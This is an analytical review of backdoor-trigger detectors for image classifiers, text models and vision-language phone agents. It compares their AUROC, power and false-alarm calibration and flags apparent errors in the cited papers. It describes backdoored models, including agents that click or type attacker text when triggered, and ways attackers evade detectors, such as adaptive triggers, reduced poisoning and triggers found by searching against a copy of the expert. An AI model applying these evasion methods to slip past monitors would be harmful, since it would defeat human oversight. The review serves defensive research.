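The average FPR tracked α for all ten image attacks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, both at the β of 0.5 used in the main runs and at 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. SCM reuses the calibration set, which should cause more excess false alarms as β falls, so the result at β = 0.3 is mildly reassuring.

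### Triggered images

The false-alarm plots test CBD's threshold. To test the score, Xian and colleagues report AUROC, shown here for SCM and for Euclidean distance on the same latent vectors:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, Euclidean | CIFAR-10, SCM | GTSRB, Euclidean | GTSRB, SCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| TrojanNN | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Blended | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
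| SIG | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| WaNet | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| Dynamic | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SSBA | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| TaCT | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Adaptive Blend | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Adaptive Patch | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.87 |

SCM equalled or beat all three competing methods in every row. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC never fell below 0.92. On GTSRB, it was 0.99 against six attacks but only 0.76 against SIG and 0.71 against TaCT.

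The SIG result may be weak because the attack worked only about 80% of the time. If the triggered images on which it failed had been indistinguishable from clean ones, no detector could have had an AUROC above 0.90, and missing those images would have done no harm. But SCM reached 0.97 against SIG on CIFAR-10, where the attack also failed about a fifth of the time. Either SCM can detect the SIG trigger even when the attack fails, or the evaluation included only the successful images.

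Unequal class sizes are another possible reason, since some traffic signs are much rarer than others in GTSRB. In tests on training data, Lin and colleagues found that STRIP caught 98.5% of samples poisoned with a BadNets patch, at an FPR of 10.3%, when the classes were equal in size. When the largest class had 200 times as many images as the smallest, STRIP caught 18.6% at an FPR of 20.1%, slightly worse than flagging at random. Imbalance can't be the whole explanation for SCM, though, because SCM scored 0.99 against six other attacks on the same traffic signs.

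### Scores below chance

On GTSRB, a random image carrying the SSBA trigger was farther from the centre, by Euclidean distance, than a random clean image only 22% of the time. A detector that flags the most distant inputs would therefore mostly flag clean images.

A made-up example with two latent features shows how this can happen while the Mahalanobis distance still works. Clean inputs have a standard deviation of 10 along the first feature and 0.1 along the second. Triggered inputs have a standard deviation of only 5 along the first feature, because the network represents them more alike, and the trigger adds 1 to the second feature. The average squared Euclidean distance is 100 for clean inputs and 26 for triggered ones, and the AUROC is about 0.31. The squared Mahalanobis distance, which divides each feature's squared deviation by its clean variance, averages 2 for clean inputs and about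 101 for triggered ones, so it separates them almost perfectly.

SCM keeps much of this advantage even at β = 0.5 if most of the 512 directions vary little. If ten directions shared all the variance equally, a shift along any of the other 502 would, after shrinkage, still add 52 times as much to the score as an equal shift along one of the ten. Euclidean distance would weight both shifts equally. This difference in weighting would explain how the two scores can differ so much on the same vectors.

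Reversing the Euclidean score would raise its 0.22 against SSBA to 0.78 but lower its 0.97 against BadNets to 0.03. A defender without triggered inputs can't know which attack to expect, and so can't know whether to reverse the score.

Inverted scores also occur with other kinds of data. *STEP* (2026), which compares backdoor detectors for speech models, reports an AUROC of 0.048 for the TeCo detector against one attack. TeCo corrupts each input and measures how the model reacts. In this case, the corruptions disrupted clean speech more than they disrupted the trigger.

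### The 300% claim

In their abstract, Xian and colleagues claim to improve detection power, measured by AUROC, by up to 300% over the best existing defence on adaptive attacks. They identify that defence as STRIP. In their results, SCM's AUROC is at most 2.6 times STRIP's (0.87 against 0.33, for Adaptive Patch on GTSRB), an increase of 164%.

Even the correct percentage would be misleading, because STRIP's AUROC of 0.33 is worse than guessing. Random scores have an AUROC of 0.5, so a perfect detector improves on them by only 100%. A larger percentage is possible only if the baseline tends to rank inputs the wrong way round, and the percentage grows as the baseline gets worse.

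The differences in AUROC are a better guide. In half of the 20 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, SCM beat the best of the three baselines by at least 0.13, a substantial lead. On CIFAR-10, for example, SCM scored 0.97 against the SSBA attack, while the best baseline scored 0.68.

### Shrinkage, and two rows that look swapped

An appendix gives SCM's AUROC on GTSRB at three other values of β. The column for 0.5 comes from the main results:

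| Attack | β = 0.3 | β = 0.4 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| TaCT | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Blended | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Adaptive Blend | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Adaptive Patch | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.87 | 0.992 |

The values in the first three rows fall steadily. Those in the last two rows do so only if the two values at β = 0.5 are swapped, so the main table probably has Adaptive Blend and Adaptive Patch reversed. If so, Adaptive Blend was the harder of the two attacks to detect on GTSRB.

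It isn't clear whether the mistake also affects the other detectors. If whole rows were swapped, STRIP's 0.33 belongs to Adaptive Blend and the largest ratio is still 2.6. If only SCM's values were swapped, the ratio is 0.99 to 0.33, or 3. That may be where the 300% came from, although three times as high is an increase of 200%.

In the CIFAR-10 appendix, SCM's AUROC against Blended and Adaptive Blend is identical to three decimal places at all four values of β (0.971, 0.968, 0.963 and 0.961). Two attacks are very unlikely to match so closely four times, so the appendix may show the same scores twice. The evidence that SCM detects Adaptive Blend on CIFAR-10 is therefore weaker than it looks.

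Xian and colleagues describe the variation with β as minimal, which is true for attacks that SCM detects almost perfectly. But against TaCT on GTSRB, raising β from 0.3 to 0.6 increased the share of pairs that SCM ranked wrongly from 23% to 33%. No attack on either dataset became easier to detect as β rose, which suggests that much of the signal lies in directions where clean inputs vary little. Xian and colleagues report no results for β below 0.3 on these datasets, so the best setting may be lower.

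The authors chose β = 0.5, which gave an AUROC about 0.06 lower against TaCT and 0.07 lower against SIG than β = 0.3. A defender couldn't have found this out, because measuring AUROC requires triggered inputs.

### What AUROC leaves out

A service that can tolerate false alarms on 1% of clean inputs needs to know how many triggered inputs it would catch at that rate. AUROC sets only loose limits on this. If A is the AUROC, the power at α = 1% is at least

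(A − 0.99)/0.01,

or zero if this is negative. An AUROC of 0.999 therefore guarantees a power of at least 90%, while 0.99 guarantees nothing, because the top 1% of clean inputs could outscore every triggered one. At the other extreme, a detector with TaCT's 0.71 could catch up to 72% of triggered inputs at α = 1%. It would do so if those inputs scored just below the top 1% of clean ones and the remaining triggered inputs scored below every clean one.

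The normal model gives a rough idea of what lies between these limits. If clean and triggered scores were both normal with equal variance, SCM's results would imply the following:

| AUROC | Example | Power at α = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | WaNet on GTSRB | 83% |
| 0.96 | Blended on CIFAR-10 | 56% |
| 0.92 | TaCT on CIFAR-10 | 37% |
| 0.76 | SIG on GTSRB | 9% |
| 0.71 | TaCT on GTSRB | 6% |

These figures are illustrations rather than estimates, because real scores may not follow this model. But the table shows that even a detector with an AUROC above 0.9 can miss most of the triggered inputs.

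Xian and colleagues also publish ROC curves and report that SCM clearly improved power at low FPRs on Tiny ImageNet, against both Blended and WaNet. They don't give the power at the thresholds CBD sets, which is an important omission. At a 1% cap, CBD's fallback threshold has an average FPR of only about 0.1%, and even an AUROC of 0.999 doesn't guarantee any power at that FPR.

*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) reports one point on the ROC curve, the FPR at a power of 95%, alongside the AUROC. It treats AUROC as the main measure because in practice a defender would struggle to set a threshold that catches exactly 95% of backdoored samples. For screening, power at a fixed FPR is more practical, because the defender can set the FPR using clean inputs alone.

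### Text, other networks and less poison

SCM beat its rivals less consistently on text. Xian and colleagues tested two attacks on BERT, SOS and LWP. On IMDB, SCM beat all its rivals. On SST-2, it clearly beat STRIP, but Euclidean distance and MAD both did better against SOS, so weighting directions by their clean variation doesn't always help. The heavier shrinkage used for text (β = 0.7) may have hidden some of the SOS signal if that signal lay in directions with little clean variation.

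With VGG19 in place of ResNet18, SCM beat the other detectors against every attack tested on CIFAR-10 and most of those tested on GTSRB.

When the poisoned share of the CIFAR-10 training data fell from 5% to 0.3%, SCM's AUROC stayed at 0.99 against BadNets and 0.96 against Blended. It dropped from 0.94 to 0.88 against WaNet and from 0.97 to 0.92 against SSBA.

SCM ranked twice as many pairs wrongly against WaNet at 0.3% poisoning as at 5%, and more than twice as many against SSBA, though the authors again call the variation minimal. A network that has seen fewer poisoned samples may respond less strongly to the trigger. The trigger may also work less often, which would make the attack less effective as well as harder to detect. The authors don't report attack success at each level, so we can't tell from these figures whether poisoning less data is a good way to evade SCM.

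In another comparison on GTSRB, they tested SPECTRE, which filters training data and also rescales latent directions by their variation. Its AUROC was 0.96 against BadNets but only 0.56 against SSBA, where SCM's was 0.99. They caution that SPECTRE was designed for a different task, cleaning training data that the defender has.

### Later latent-space detectors

No other group seems to have rerun SCM. A year later, Hou and colleagues also used ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but the detectors they name as comparisons are STRIP, TeCo and SCALE-UP. The closest later result is from Kou and colleagues, who studied agents that operate phone apps. They measured an AUROC of 0.79 for the Mahalanobis distance on one backdoor, but only among steps that the same distance had already flagged as unusual.

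Work on training data gives a better idea of how much SCM loses by not knowing the direction of the trigger's shift. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on the suspect data and examines its latent features. For each sample, it finds the closest mixture of clean features from the same class and subtracts it. It then looks for a shift shared by many of the remainders in a class, and scores each sample by how far it lies in that direction. Under the paper's normal model, this score ranks samples in the same order as the likelihood ratio.

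With 30 clean samples per class, the latent-distance detector caught more than 99.5% of poisoned samples on average, at an average FPR below 2%, on each of three image datasets. The attacks included WaNet, TaCT and Adaptive Blend. Some older latent-space methods did much worse in the same tests on CIFAR-10. Beatrix caught 46.5% of TaCT's poisoned samples at an FPR of 2.7%. SPECTRE caught 53.6% of WaNet's at an FPR of 2.4%, although Yang and colleagues had given it the target class and the number of poisoned samples.

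Someone screening a downloaded model can't use this method directly, because finding a shared shift requires many poisoned samples at once. But the result suggests that a shared direction exists even for some attacks designed to avoid detection in latent space, though a distance score like SCM's makes poor use of it.

Reading more than one layer can also improve on a single distance. Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TED++*, plotted ResNet18's representations of clean and triggered images at four layers under a Trojan attack. The two groups overlapped at first, separated in the middle layers and overlapped again at the end. A detector that reads only the last layer might therefore miss the separation.

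SCM's results don't support this for that attack, assuming the two set-ups are similar. SCM uses only the last layer, yet its AUROC against TrojanNN on CIFAR-10 was 0.99. The plots reduce hundreds of features to two dimensions, which can hide differences in directions with little variation.

Le and colleagues build their detector from the distances between clean inputs at each layer. An input that lies too far from the clean examples of its class gets the worst possible rank at that layer, and other inputs get a rank based on their nearest clean neighbour. The detector then flags inputs whose sequence of ranks across the layers is unusual. They report near-perfect detection with only five clean inputs per class. TED, an earlier version without the distance limit, had an AUROC below 0.7 on CIFAR-10 with fewer than 100 clean inputs. Five inputs per class is 50 in total on CIFAR-10, which would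 be far too few for SCM to estimate a 512-by-512 covariance without heavy shrinkage, so a method like this may suit a defender with little clean data. But with only 50 calibration scores, the defender can't certify an FPR below 5.8% with δ = 5%, however good the detector is.

### Attacks meant to reduce latent separation

Xian and colleagues chose two further attacks to make triggered inputs harder to tell from clean ones in latent space. One was LIRA, an existing attack, and the other was M-attack, which they designed themselves. Their AUROC results on GTSRB were:

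| Attack | SCM | FREQ | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIRA | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| M-attack | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

FREQ looks for traces of the trigger in an image's frequencies, and SCALE-UP checks whether the prediction stays the same when the pixel values are multiplied. SCM still scored highest, but it beat FREQ by only 0.02 against M-attack. In the normal model, SCM's results correspond to a power of about 21% against LIRA and 15% against M-attack at α = 1%.

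The authors call this a slight dip compared with attacks such as BadNets and SSBA. But on the same dataset, SCM did worse against SIG and TaCT, neither of which was designed with SCM in mind, so M-attack is unlikely to be the worst case. Defenders who design an attack on their own method also have less reason to keep improving the attack than a real attacker would.

An attacker who controls the hardware can split a backdoor between a model and the chip that runs it, as *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) shows. According to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, detectors that screen individual inputs did about as well as random guessing against this attack.

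## Estimating the ratio from model outputs

A latent distance captures only half of the likelihood ratio, because it measures how unusual an input would be among clean inputs but not how common it would be among triggered ones. The backdoored network may supply some of the missing information, since it has learned to respond to the trigger. In *BaDExpert*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023) try to extract this information by making two altered copies of the network, one that keeps the backdoor and one that mostly loses it.

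### Separating the backdoor from normal behaviour

To make the first copy, the "backdoor expert", they mislabel 2,000 clean images, giving each the label of the next class. They train the copy on these images for one pass, with a low learning rate (the size of each training step). On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from about 94% to roughly 45%, while the trigger worked almost as often as before. With a learning rate ten times higher, the copy lost the backdoor too. Random wrong labels worked about as well as shifted ones.

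The second copy trains on the same images with their correct labels, for ten passes at a much higher learning rate. Its accuracy drops to almost zero at first, then recovers to about 80%, but the backdoor stays weaker than in the original.

For an input x, let y be the original network's prediction, B(y|x) the expert's confidence in y, and C(y|x) the comparison copy's confidence in y. The score is B(y|x)/C(y|x). Xie and colleagues use the inverse, C(y|x)/B(y|x), and flag low values. If a trigger makes the network classify a dog as a cat, the expert might give "cat" 0.95 and the comparison copy 0.05, for a score of 19. For a clean picture of a cat, the confidences might be 0.1 and 0.8, for a score of 0.125.

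Comparing predicted labels alone would cause far too many false alarms. The original model is 94% accurate and the expert is 45% accurate, so both must be right on at least 39% of clean images. Flagging every image on which their labels agree would therefore give an FPR of at least 39%.

### Does the Neyman-Pearson lemma apply?

Xie and colleagues justify the score with the Neyman-Pearson lemma. They argue that if both copies are well calibrated, one on triggered inputs and the other on clean ones, the ratio of their confidences is a likelihood ratio. But the lemma uses the probability of the observation under each hypothesis, whereas a confidence is the probability of a label given the observation.

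Let p and q be the clean and triggered distributions, and suppose that the copies are perfect, so that C(y|x) = p(y|x) and B(y|x) = q(y|x). By Bayes' rule,

B(y|x)/C(y|x) = [q(x, y)/p(x, y)] × [p(x)/q(x)].

The first factor is the likelihood ratio for an image together with its label. The confidence ratio is guaranteed to rank inputs in the same order as this factor only if the second factor is constant. Since p and q both have total probability 1, the constant would have to be 1, so clean and triggered images would have the same distribution. This is true in the game studied by Christiano and colleagues, where only the function's answer can reveal the trigger, but not when the trigger is a sticker that rarely appears in ordinary pictures.

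The label being tested is the network's own prediction, which x determines, so it adds no information beyond x. The best score is therefore q(x)/p(x), which the confidence ratio omits.

Suppose a sticker appears in 50% of triggered images and 0.1% of clean ones, and the two confidences for images with the sticker are 0.9 and 0.3. Suppose also that 5% of the images in each group are blurred, with confidences of 0.8 and 0.1. The confidence ratio is 3 for images with the sticker and 8 for blurred images, so the detector would flag the blurred images first. But the sticker is 500 times as common in triggered images as in clean ones, whereas blur is equally common in both and so isn't evidence of a trigger.

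Calibration is also too weak a condition for the argument to hold. A model is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the inputs it labels with 90% confidence have that label. With ten equally common classes, a comparison copy that gave every class 10% on every image would be calibrated. An expert that always gave the target class 100% would be calibrated too, because every triggered image has that label. The score would then be 10 for every image classified as the target class and 0 for the rest, so using it would be the same as using the crude detector that flags every "7".

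A better argument for the score doesn't require it to be optimal. If both copies gave exact probabilities, the expert's confidence would be 1 for the target class and 0 for any other. The score for images classified as the target class would then be 1/p(y|x), which would be high when the network classifies a picture that looks like a dog as "cat". A successful trigger produces this kind of mismatch.

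Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they can't ensure calibration, and their experiments use a different score. They flag an input when

min{C/(γB), (1 − B)/(γ − C)}

is low, with γ = 0.5 and the second denominator kept above zero. An input with B = 0.999 and C = 0.3 gets 0.005, while one with B = 0.5 and C = 0.1 gets 0.4, so the first is far more suspicious. The plain ratio B/C ranks them in the opposite order, at 3.3 and 5. The lemma therefore couldn't justify both scores.

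The new score was designed to fit the observed confidences of clean and triggered inputs, illustrated with the WaNet attack. A defender has no triggered inputs to plot, but γ was kept at 0.5 throughout the main experiments, not tuned separately for each attack.

### How BaDExpert performed

Against WaNet on CIFAR-10, BaDExpert had an AUROC of 99.7% and caught over 97% of triggered inputs at an FPR below 1%. Xie and colleagues also report how often each attack succeeded before and after screening, with the FPR fixed at 1%. Those figures give the detector's power on inputs where the attack works. The table adds SCM's AUROC from Xian and colleagues' tests on the same dataset:

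| Attack | SCM, AUROC | BaDExpert, AUROC | BaDExpert, power at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Blended | 0.96 | 0.99 | 88% |
| SIG | 0.97 | 1.00 | 98% |
| WaNet | 0.93 | 1.00 | 98% |
| Dynamic | 1.00 | 0.99 | 84% |
| SSBA | 0.97 | 0.96 | 99% |

Where BaDExpert's AUROC is lowest in the table, its power is among its highest. One reason may be that Xie and colleagues measured AUROC on images with added noise and power on ordinary ones. The test conditions also differed between the two detectors, since BaDExpert used twice as many clean images, while several of the attacks it was tested against poisoned only 0.3% of the training data. Given these differences, the table suggests an advantage against WaNet but doesn't establish it.

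BaDExpert also did well outside CIFAR-10. On GTSRB, its AUROC was at least 99.9% against seven planted backdoors, but 92.8% against a "natural" one, a trigger that works on a network trained only on clean data. On ImageNet, its AUROC was at least 99.9% against every planted backdoor tested, including those in a vision transformer. Against an attack that replaces part of a finished network's weights, its AUROC was 100% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This is encouraging for detecting backdoors that, like Lazarus, involve no poisoned data.

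The method needs a fair amount of clean data. Against the Blended attack, AUROC fell from 99.2% with 2,000 clean images to 95.1% with 400, 91.2% with 200 and 72.9% with 100.

An attacker who knows the method can make a similar expert and search for a new trigger that still works on the original network but not on the expert. Averaged over eight settings of this search, AUROC was 87.0% for a network backdoored with BadNets and 57.6% for one backdoored with Blended. The paper's main results include only the first figure. In the worst case, the new trigger worked 96.7% of the time and the AUROC was 36.4%, well below chance.

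Xie and colleagues respond that evasion makes the trigger easier to see. They measure visibility by adding up the trigger's opacity over all pixels, which gives 59 in the worst case. The ordinary Blended trigger, at 20% opacity over 1,024 pixels, scores about 205. The total therefore doesn't show that evasion makes the trigger much more visible, though the new trigger may be more concentrated and so more noticeable.

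### NPDT, a layer that removes the trigger

*Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to repair backdoored networks and a detector based on it, NPDT. The repair method inserts one small layer, called a neural polarizer, near the end of the network and trains only that layer. In its basic form, the layer is a linear transformation initialized to leave the features unchanged.

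The layer has to learn to remove a trigger that the defender has never seen, so Zhu and colleagues train it on substitutes. For each clean image, they compute a small change that pushes the network towards a chosen wrong class, then train the layer so that the network still predicts the correct class. They do this for every possible target class. In use, the layer guards against whichever class the original network predicts, because that class is the attacker's target if an attack has succeeded.

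NPDT flags an input if inserting the layer changes the predicted label. This resembles the comparison half of BaDExpert, reduced to a yes-or-no answer. NPDT does not estimate a likelihood ratio.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the repaired network's error on triggered images is no higher than its worst-case error on small changes of the kind used in training. The theorem assumes that the trigger is no larger than those changes. On CIFAR-10 the limit is a Euclidean length of 3, which allows a typical change of only about 0.05 per pixel value if values run from 0 to 1. A 20% overlay could easily exceed that. *Neural Polarizer* (2023), which introduced the layer, found that one way of computing the training changes worked better against triggers such as Blended, and another against sample-specific triggers such as SSBA.

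### IBD-PSC, predictions that survive scaling

Hou and colleagues' detector, IBD-PSC, alters the network without further training. Batch-normalisation layers standardise a network's features, then multiply and shift them by learned amounts. IBD-PSC multiplies those learned amounts by 1.5 in several of the later layers. This disrupts the classification of clean images, but triggered images tend to keep their predicted label with high confidence.

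In IBD-PSC, the defender scales the network's last layer, then the last two, and so on, until the network misclassifies more than 60% of a small clean set. The detector uses that version and four others, each with one more scaled layer than the one before. The score is their average confidence in the label the original network predicted, and the detector flags the input if the score exceeds 0.9.

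The paper's theorem offers an explanation. Under its assumptions, once scaling makes a backdoored network's features large enough, the network assigns every input to the attacker's target class. The network already assigns triggered inputs to that class, so scaling doesn't change their label.

Clean members of the target class also keep their label, so they are likely to cause false alarms. Hou and colleagues reduced this problem by using confidence instead of label agreement. Against BadNets, this cut the FPR within the target class from 88% to 0.2%. Against WaNet, the target-class FPR was still 69%, compared with 8% for the other classes.

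In their own tests, IBD-PSC had an average AUROC of 0.992 on CIFAR-10, 0.969 on GTSRB and 0.990 on 200 classes of ImageNet. It was less reliable when Zhu and colleagues compared it with NPDT on CIFAR-10, using a slightly different network:

| Attack | NPDT, power | NPDT, FPR | IBD-PSC, power | IBD-PSC, FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target | 99.8% | 6.8% | 89.6% | 8.5% |
| BadNets, many targets | 99.7% | 6.3% | 11.8% | 5.4% |
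| Blended | 99.6% | 4.2% | 99.1% | 9.2% |
| Dynamic | 99.9% | 5.9% | 46.9% | 12.5% |
| WaNet | 99.8% | 6.9% | 99.7% | 10.1% |

In the version with many targets, the trigger moves each image to the class after its own. No single class attracts every triggered input, so IBD-PSC's explanation no longer applies, and the method's power falls sharply. The Dynamic result is harder to explain, since Hou and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.983 against that attack.

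NPDT's figures probably count only triggered images on which the attack worked. The attack with many targets succeeded 74% of the time in the paper's main experiments, and when it failed, the layer would usually have no wrong label to correct.

Hou and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains the network to stay accurate on clean images after its layers are scaled. The lowest AUROC was 0.82, for WaNet. They attribute this resilience to the defender usually scaling different layers from those the attacker prepared for. An attacker who prepared for many choices of layers might do better.

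### Adding a cap on false alarms

None of these detectors comes with a finite-sample guarantee, but each could have one if the defender has clean images that were not used to build the detector.

Xie and colleagues suggest setting BaDExpert's threshold from its scores on the images used to train the two copies. As with SCM, reusing the images would set the threshold too low. In BaDExpert's case, this is because the comparison copy has learned the images' correct labels and the expert has learned to avoid them. A defender with 2,000 clean images could train on 1,500 and calibrate on the other 500. For α = 1% and δ = 5%, the exact rule sets the threshold at the 499th score, with an average FPR of 0.4%. Xie and colleagues also suggest using new inputs that someone has inspected by hand, which would also avoid reusing the training images.

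IBD-PSC's fixed threshold of 0.9 doesn't control the FPR. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the FPR at their fixed setting ranged from 1.3% to 12.5%, depending on the attack. Hou and colleagues found that 25 clean images were enough for their method, so a defender with the default 100 could use 25 to choose the layers and the other 75 to calibrate the threshold. To cap the FPR at 5% with δ = 5%, the defender would set the threshold at the highest of the 75 scores, which would give an average FPR of 1.3%. That cap would still allow frequent false alarms within the target class.

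NPDT's score is either 0 or 1, so the defender can't adjust a threshold to change the FPR, but can still certify a bound on it. If NPDT flagged 55 of 1,000 new clean images, the defender could say with 95% confidence that the true FPR is at most about 6.8%. To reduce an FPR of 5.5% to 1%, the defender could ignore a random 82% of the alarms, but power would fall to about 18%. It would be better to score each input by how little confidence the repaired network has in the original label, and calibrate that score as usual. Zhu and colleagues didn't test this.

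### What each detector requires

BaDExpert, NPDT and IBD-PSC all require the network's weights, whereas SCM needs only the latent vectors. They also differ in cost and in what they assume about the backdoor:

| Detector | Clean images used on CIFAR-10 | Preparation | Extra work per input | Assumption about the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCM | 1,000 | estimate a mean and covariance | one distance | triggered inputs lie far from the clean average |
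| BaDExpert | 2,000 | train two copies | run two more networks | training can remove normal behaviour and leave the backdoor |
| NPDT | 2,500 | train one layer | rerun the last few layers | a layer trained on artificial changes also removes the real trigger |
| IBD-PSC | 100 | choose which layers to scale | run five scaled versions | triggered predictions survive scaling |

Hou and colleagues measured a negligible increase in response time from the extra work when all the scaled networks were in memory at once, though this used more memory and computation. Training the layer for NPDT took about eight minutes on Tiny ImageNet in the faster versions, but more than eight hours in a version with a separate layer for each of the 200 classes.

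IBD-PSC needs the least clean data, but it can't run as designed on a network without batch normalisation, such as a standard vision transformer. For a defender with a few thousand clean images and full access to an image classifier, BaDExpert has the strongest published evidence at a 1% FPR. NPDT caught a larger share of triggered inputs, but its FPR was several times higher.

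## Language models, image-text encoders and agents

The detectors in the last section start from the label that a classifier gives an image. A language model instead writes a sequence of tokens, and an agent built on it may take dozens of actions to finish one task. The cap on false positives still works with any score, but the defender has to decide whether one input is an action, a task or a whole conversation. A 5% cap gives a very different guarantee in each case.

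### Steps and tasks

Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to complete a task on a phone, and a detector flags 1% of clean steps. False alarms could then interrupt anywhere from 1% to 20% of clean tasks. The share is 18% if false alarms are independent across steps, and lower if they cluster in the same tasks. Some clustering is likely because consecutive screens look alike.

Dependence between steps of the same task also weakens the calibration. Three hundred steps from 15 tasks give the defender less information than 300 steps from separate tasks. They also aren't exchangeable with a step from a new task, because calibration steps share tasks with one another but not with the new step.

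Whole tasks can be exchangeable even when the steps inside them are not. The defender can score each clean task by its highest step score, then set the threshold by rank as before. A task's score exceeds the threshold if and only if the score of at least one step does, so the detector can still stop the agent at that step.

To certify with δ = 5% that at most 1% of clean tasks cause an alarm, the exact rule needs 299 clean tasks. With only 15, it can't certify a rate below 18%. The threshold also has to be stricter, because with 20 independent steps per task, a 1% cap per task allows an FPR of only about 0.05% per step. In the normal model with Δ = 4, that cuts the power on a single triggered step from 95% to 76%, although the detector gets several chances if the trigger stays on the screen.

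### Testing whether the instruction controls the agent

Kou and colleagues screen an agent's individual steps. In each step, the agent receives an instruction and a screenshot and responds with an action, such as a click at certain coordinates. Their detector, IDEA, uses the agent's "decision state", the last-layer vector from which the agent produces the first token of its action. This vector has 2,048 dimensions in the main experiments.

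IDEA makes two measurements, but only on steps whose decision state lies beyond a preset Mahalanobis distance from the clean mean.

It replaces the instruction with up to four others, such as "Click on the 'Settings' element", and measures how far the decision state moves. A clean agent follows the new instruction, so its state moves a long way. If a trigger controls the agent, the instruction has less effect, so the state moves less. STRIP applies much the same idea by blending images.

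IDEA also blurs up to four regions of the screenshot, one at a time, and records the largest movement. Blurring the trigger should have an unusually large effect.

Both movements tend to be larger for unusual states, even on clean steps. Kou and colleagues therefore fit the typical size of each movement at a given distance from the clean mean. Let u be how far the effect of blurring lies above its typical value, and v how far the effect of changing the instruction lies below its own, both in standard deviations. The score is

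√(max(u, 0)² + max(v, 0)²).

One triggered step had u = 1.35 and v = 3.63, which gives a score of 3.87. A negative value counts as zero, so it can't cancel out a trigger that shows up in the other measurement.

Kou and colleagues avoid SCM's mistake of fitting and calibrating on the same data. They use one set of clean steps for the mean and covariance, another for the preset distance and the typical movements, and a third for the final threshold. Reusing the first set would hardly have worked, because it has fewer steps than the state has features. Without shrinkage, every step in that set gets exactly the same Mahalanobis distance, which is useless for setting a threshold.

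Split conformal calibration sets the threshold at α = 1%. This bounds the false positive rate per step, on average over calibration sets, but doesn't directly bound the rate per task. The measured rate was 0.6–0.8% per step, which would interrupt 11–15% of clean 20-step tasks if the steps were independent.

Even the per-step guarantee is only approximate in Kou and colleagues' experiments. They put all of an app's steps in one set, so two calibration steps can share an app but a calibration step and a test step can't. This is a sensible way to test new apps, but it makes apps exchangeable rather than steps. When they resampled whole apps to measure the uncertainty, the 95% interval for the FPR reached 1.2% for one attack, so the average rate seems close to the target.

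### Power at the same false-alarm rate

The experiments use five backdoored versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that reads images and text. The attacker poisoned 10% of the training steps each time:

- Patch: an icon in the corner makes the agent click a fixed point.
- Popup: a banner makes the agent click the banner.
- TypeText: an icon makes the agent type the attacker's text.
- Grounding: an icon appears at a random position, and the agent clicks it.
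- Adaptive-Blend: a faint pattern covers the screen, and the attacker trains the agent to obey changed instructions even when the pattern is present.

The attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time and barely affected ordinary performance. Kou and colleagues gave 13 other detectors thresholds by the same conformal method, which makes the comparison unusually fair. These are the shares of successful attacks that some of the detectors caught with a 1% target FPR:

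| Detector | Patch | Popup | TypeText | Grounding | Adaptive-Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEA | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 96.2% | 89.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 53.2% | 89.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance, shrunk covariance | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 51.5% | 88.8% |
| IBD-PSC | 0% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| TeCo | 0.1% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.6% |

The third row comes close to testing SCM on a model that writes its output token by token. Its distance uses the same kind of shrinkage, with the amount set by the Ledoit-Wolf formula. The distance worked about as well without shrinkage, and it nearly matched IDEA on four of the five attacks. On three larger models, the unshrunk distance caught at least 99.9% of Patch attacks at an FPR of 0.9–1.4%, though the calibration and test steps in that experiment came from overlapping tasks.

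The grounding attack is the exception. The agent's target changes with every screen, and its decision state stays close to the clean states. The distance still has an AUROC of 0.989, almost the same as IDEA's 0.991, but misses nearly half of the triggered steps.

Detectors designed for image classifiers failed almost completely. IBD-PSC had an AUROC of 0.15 against Patch, so the triggered action was less likely than a clean one to survive scaling, the opposite of what happens in image classifiers. In a separate test, SCALE-UP raised no alarms because its scores take few values, and so many clean steps had the highest score that the threshold was set there. Asking the backdoored model whether the screen or action looked suspicious caught 48% of Popup attacks and at most 3% of the others.

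This comparison favors IDEA, because Kou and colleagues settled on the final form of its score after seeing results for these five attacks. They then tested the method unchanged on two new backdoored models. Against a new full-screen pattern, IDEA caught 97.5% of triggered steps and the Mahalanobis distance caught 99.8%. Against Grounding on a different model with 7 billion parameters, IDEA caught 88.3% and the Mahalanobis distance 30.1%. An earlier, simpler version of IDEA's score caught 94.8% in the second test but only 22.8% in the first. IDEA was the only detector that did reasonably well in both tests, though it wasn't the best in either.

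Another possible bias is that the triggered screenshots came from tasks the agent had seen in training and the clean ones from tasks it hadn't, so part of the measured difference may not be due to the trigger.

IDEA is also less robust than the 1% results suggest. When the target was lowered to 0.5%, its power fell to 70% against Grounding and 57% against Adaptive-Blend, compared with 71% for the plain distance against Adaptive-Blend. At the 0.5% target, the threshold depends on only one or two calibration scores. With 200 clean calibration steps instead of about 600, IDEA's power against Adaptive-Blend at the 1% target fell to 72%, compared with 85% for the distance.

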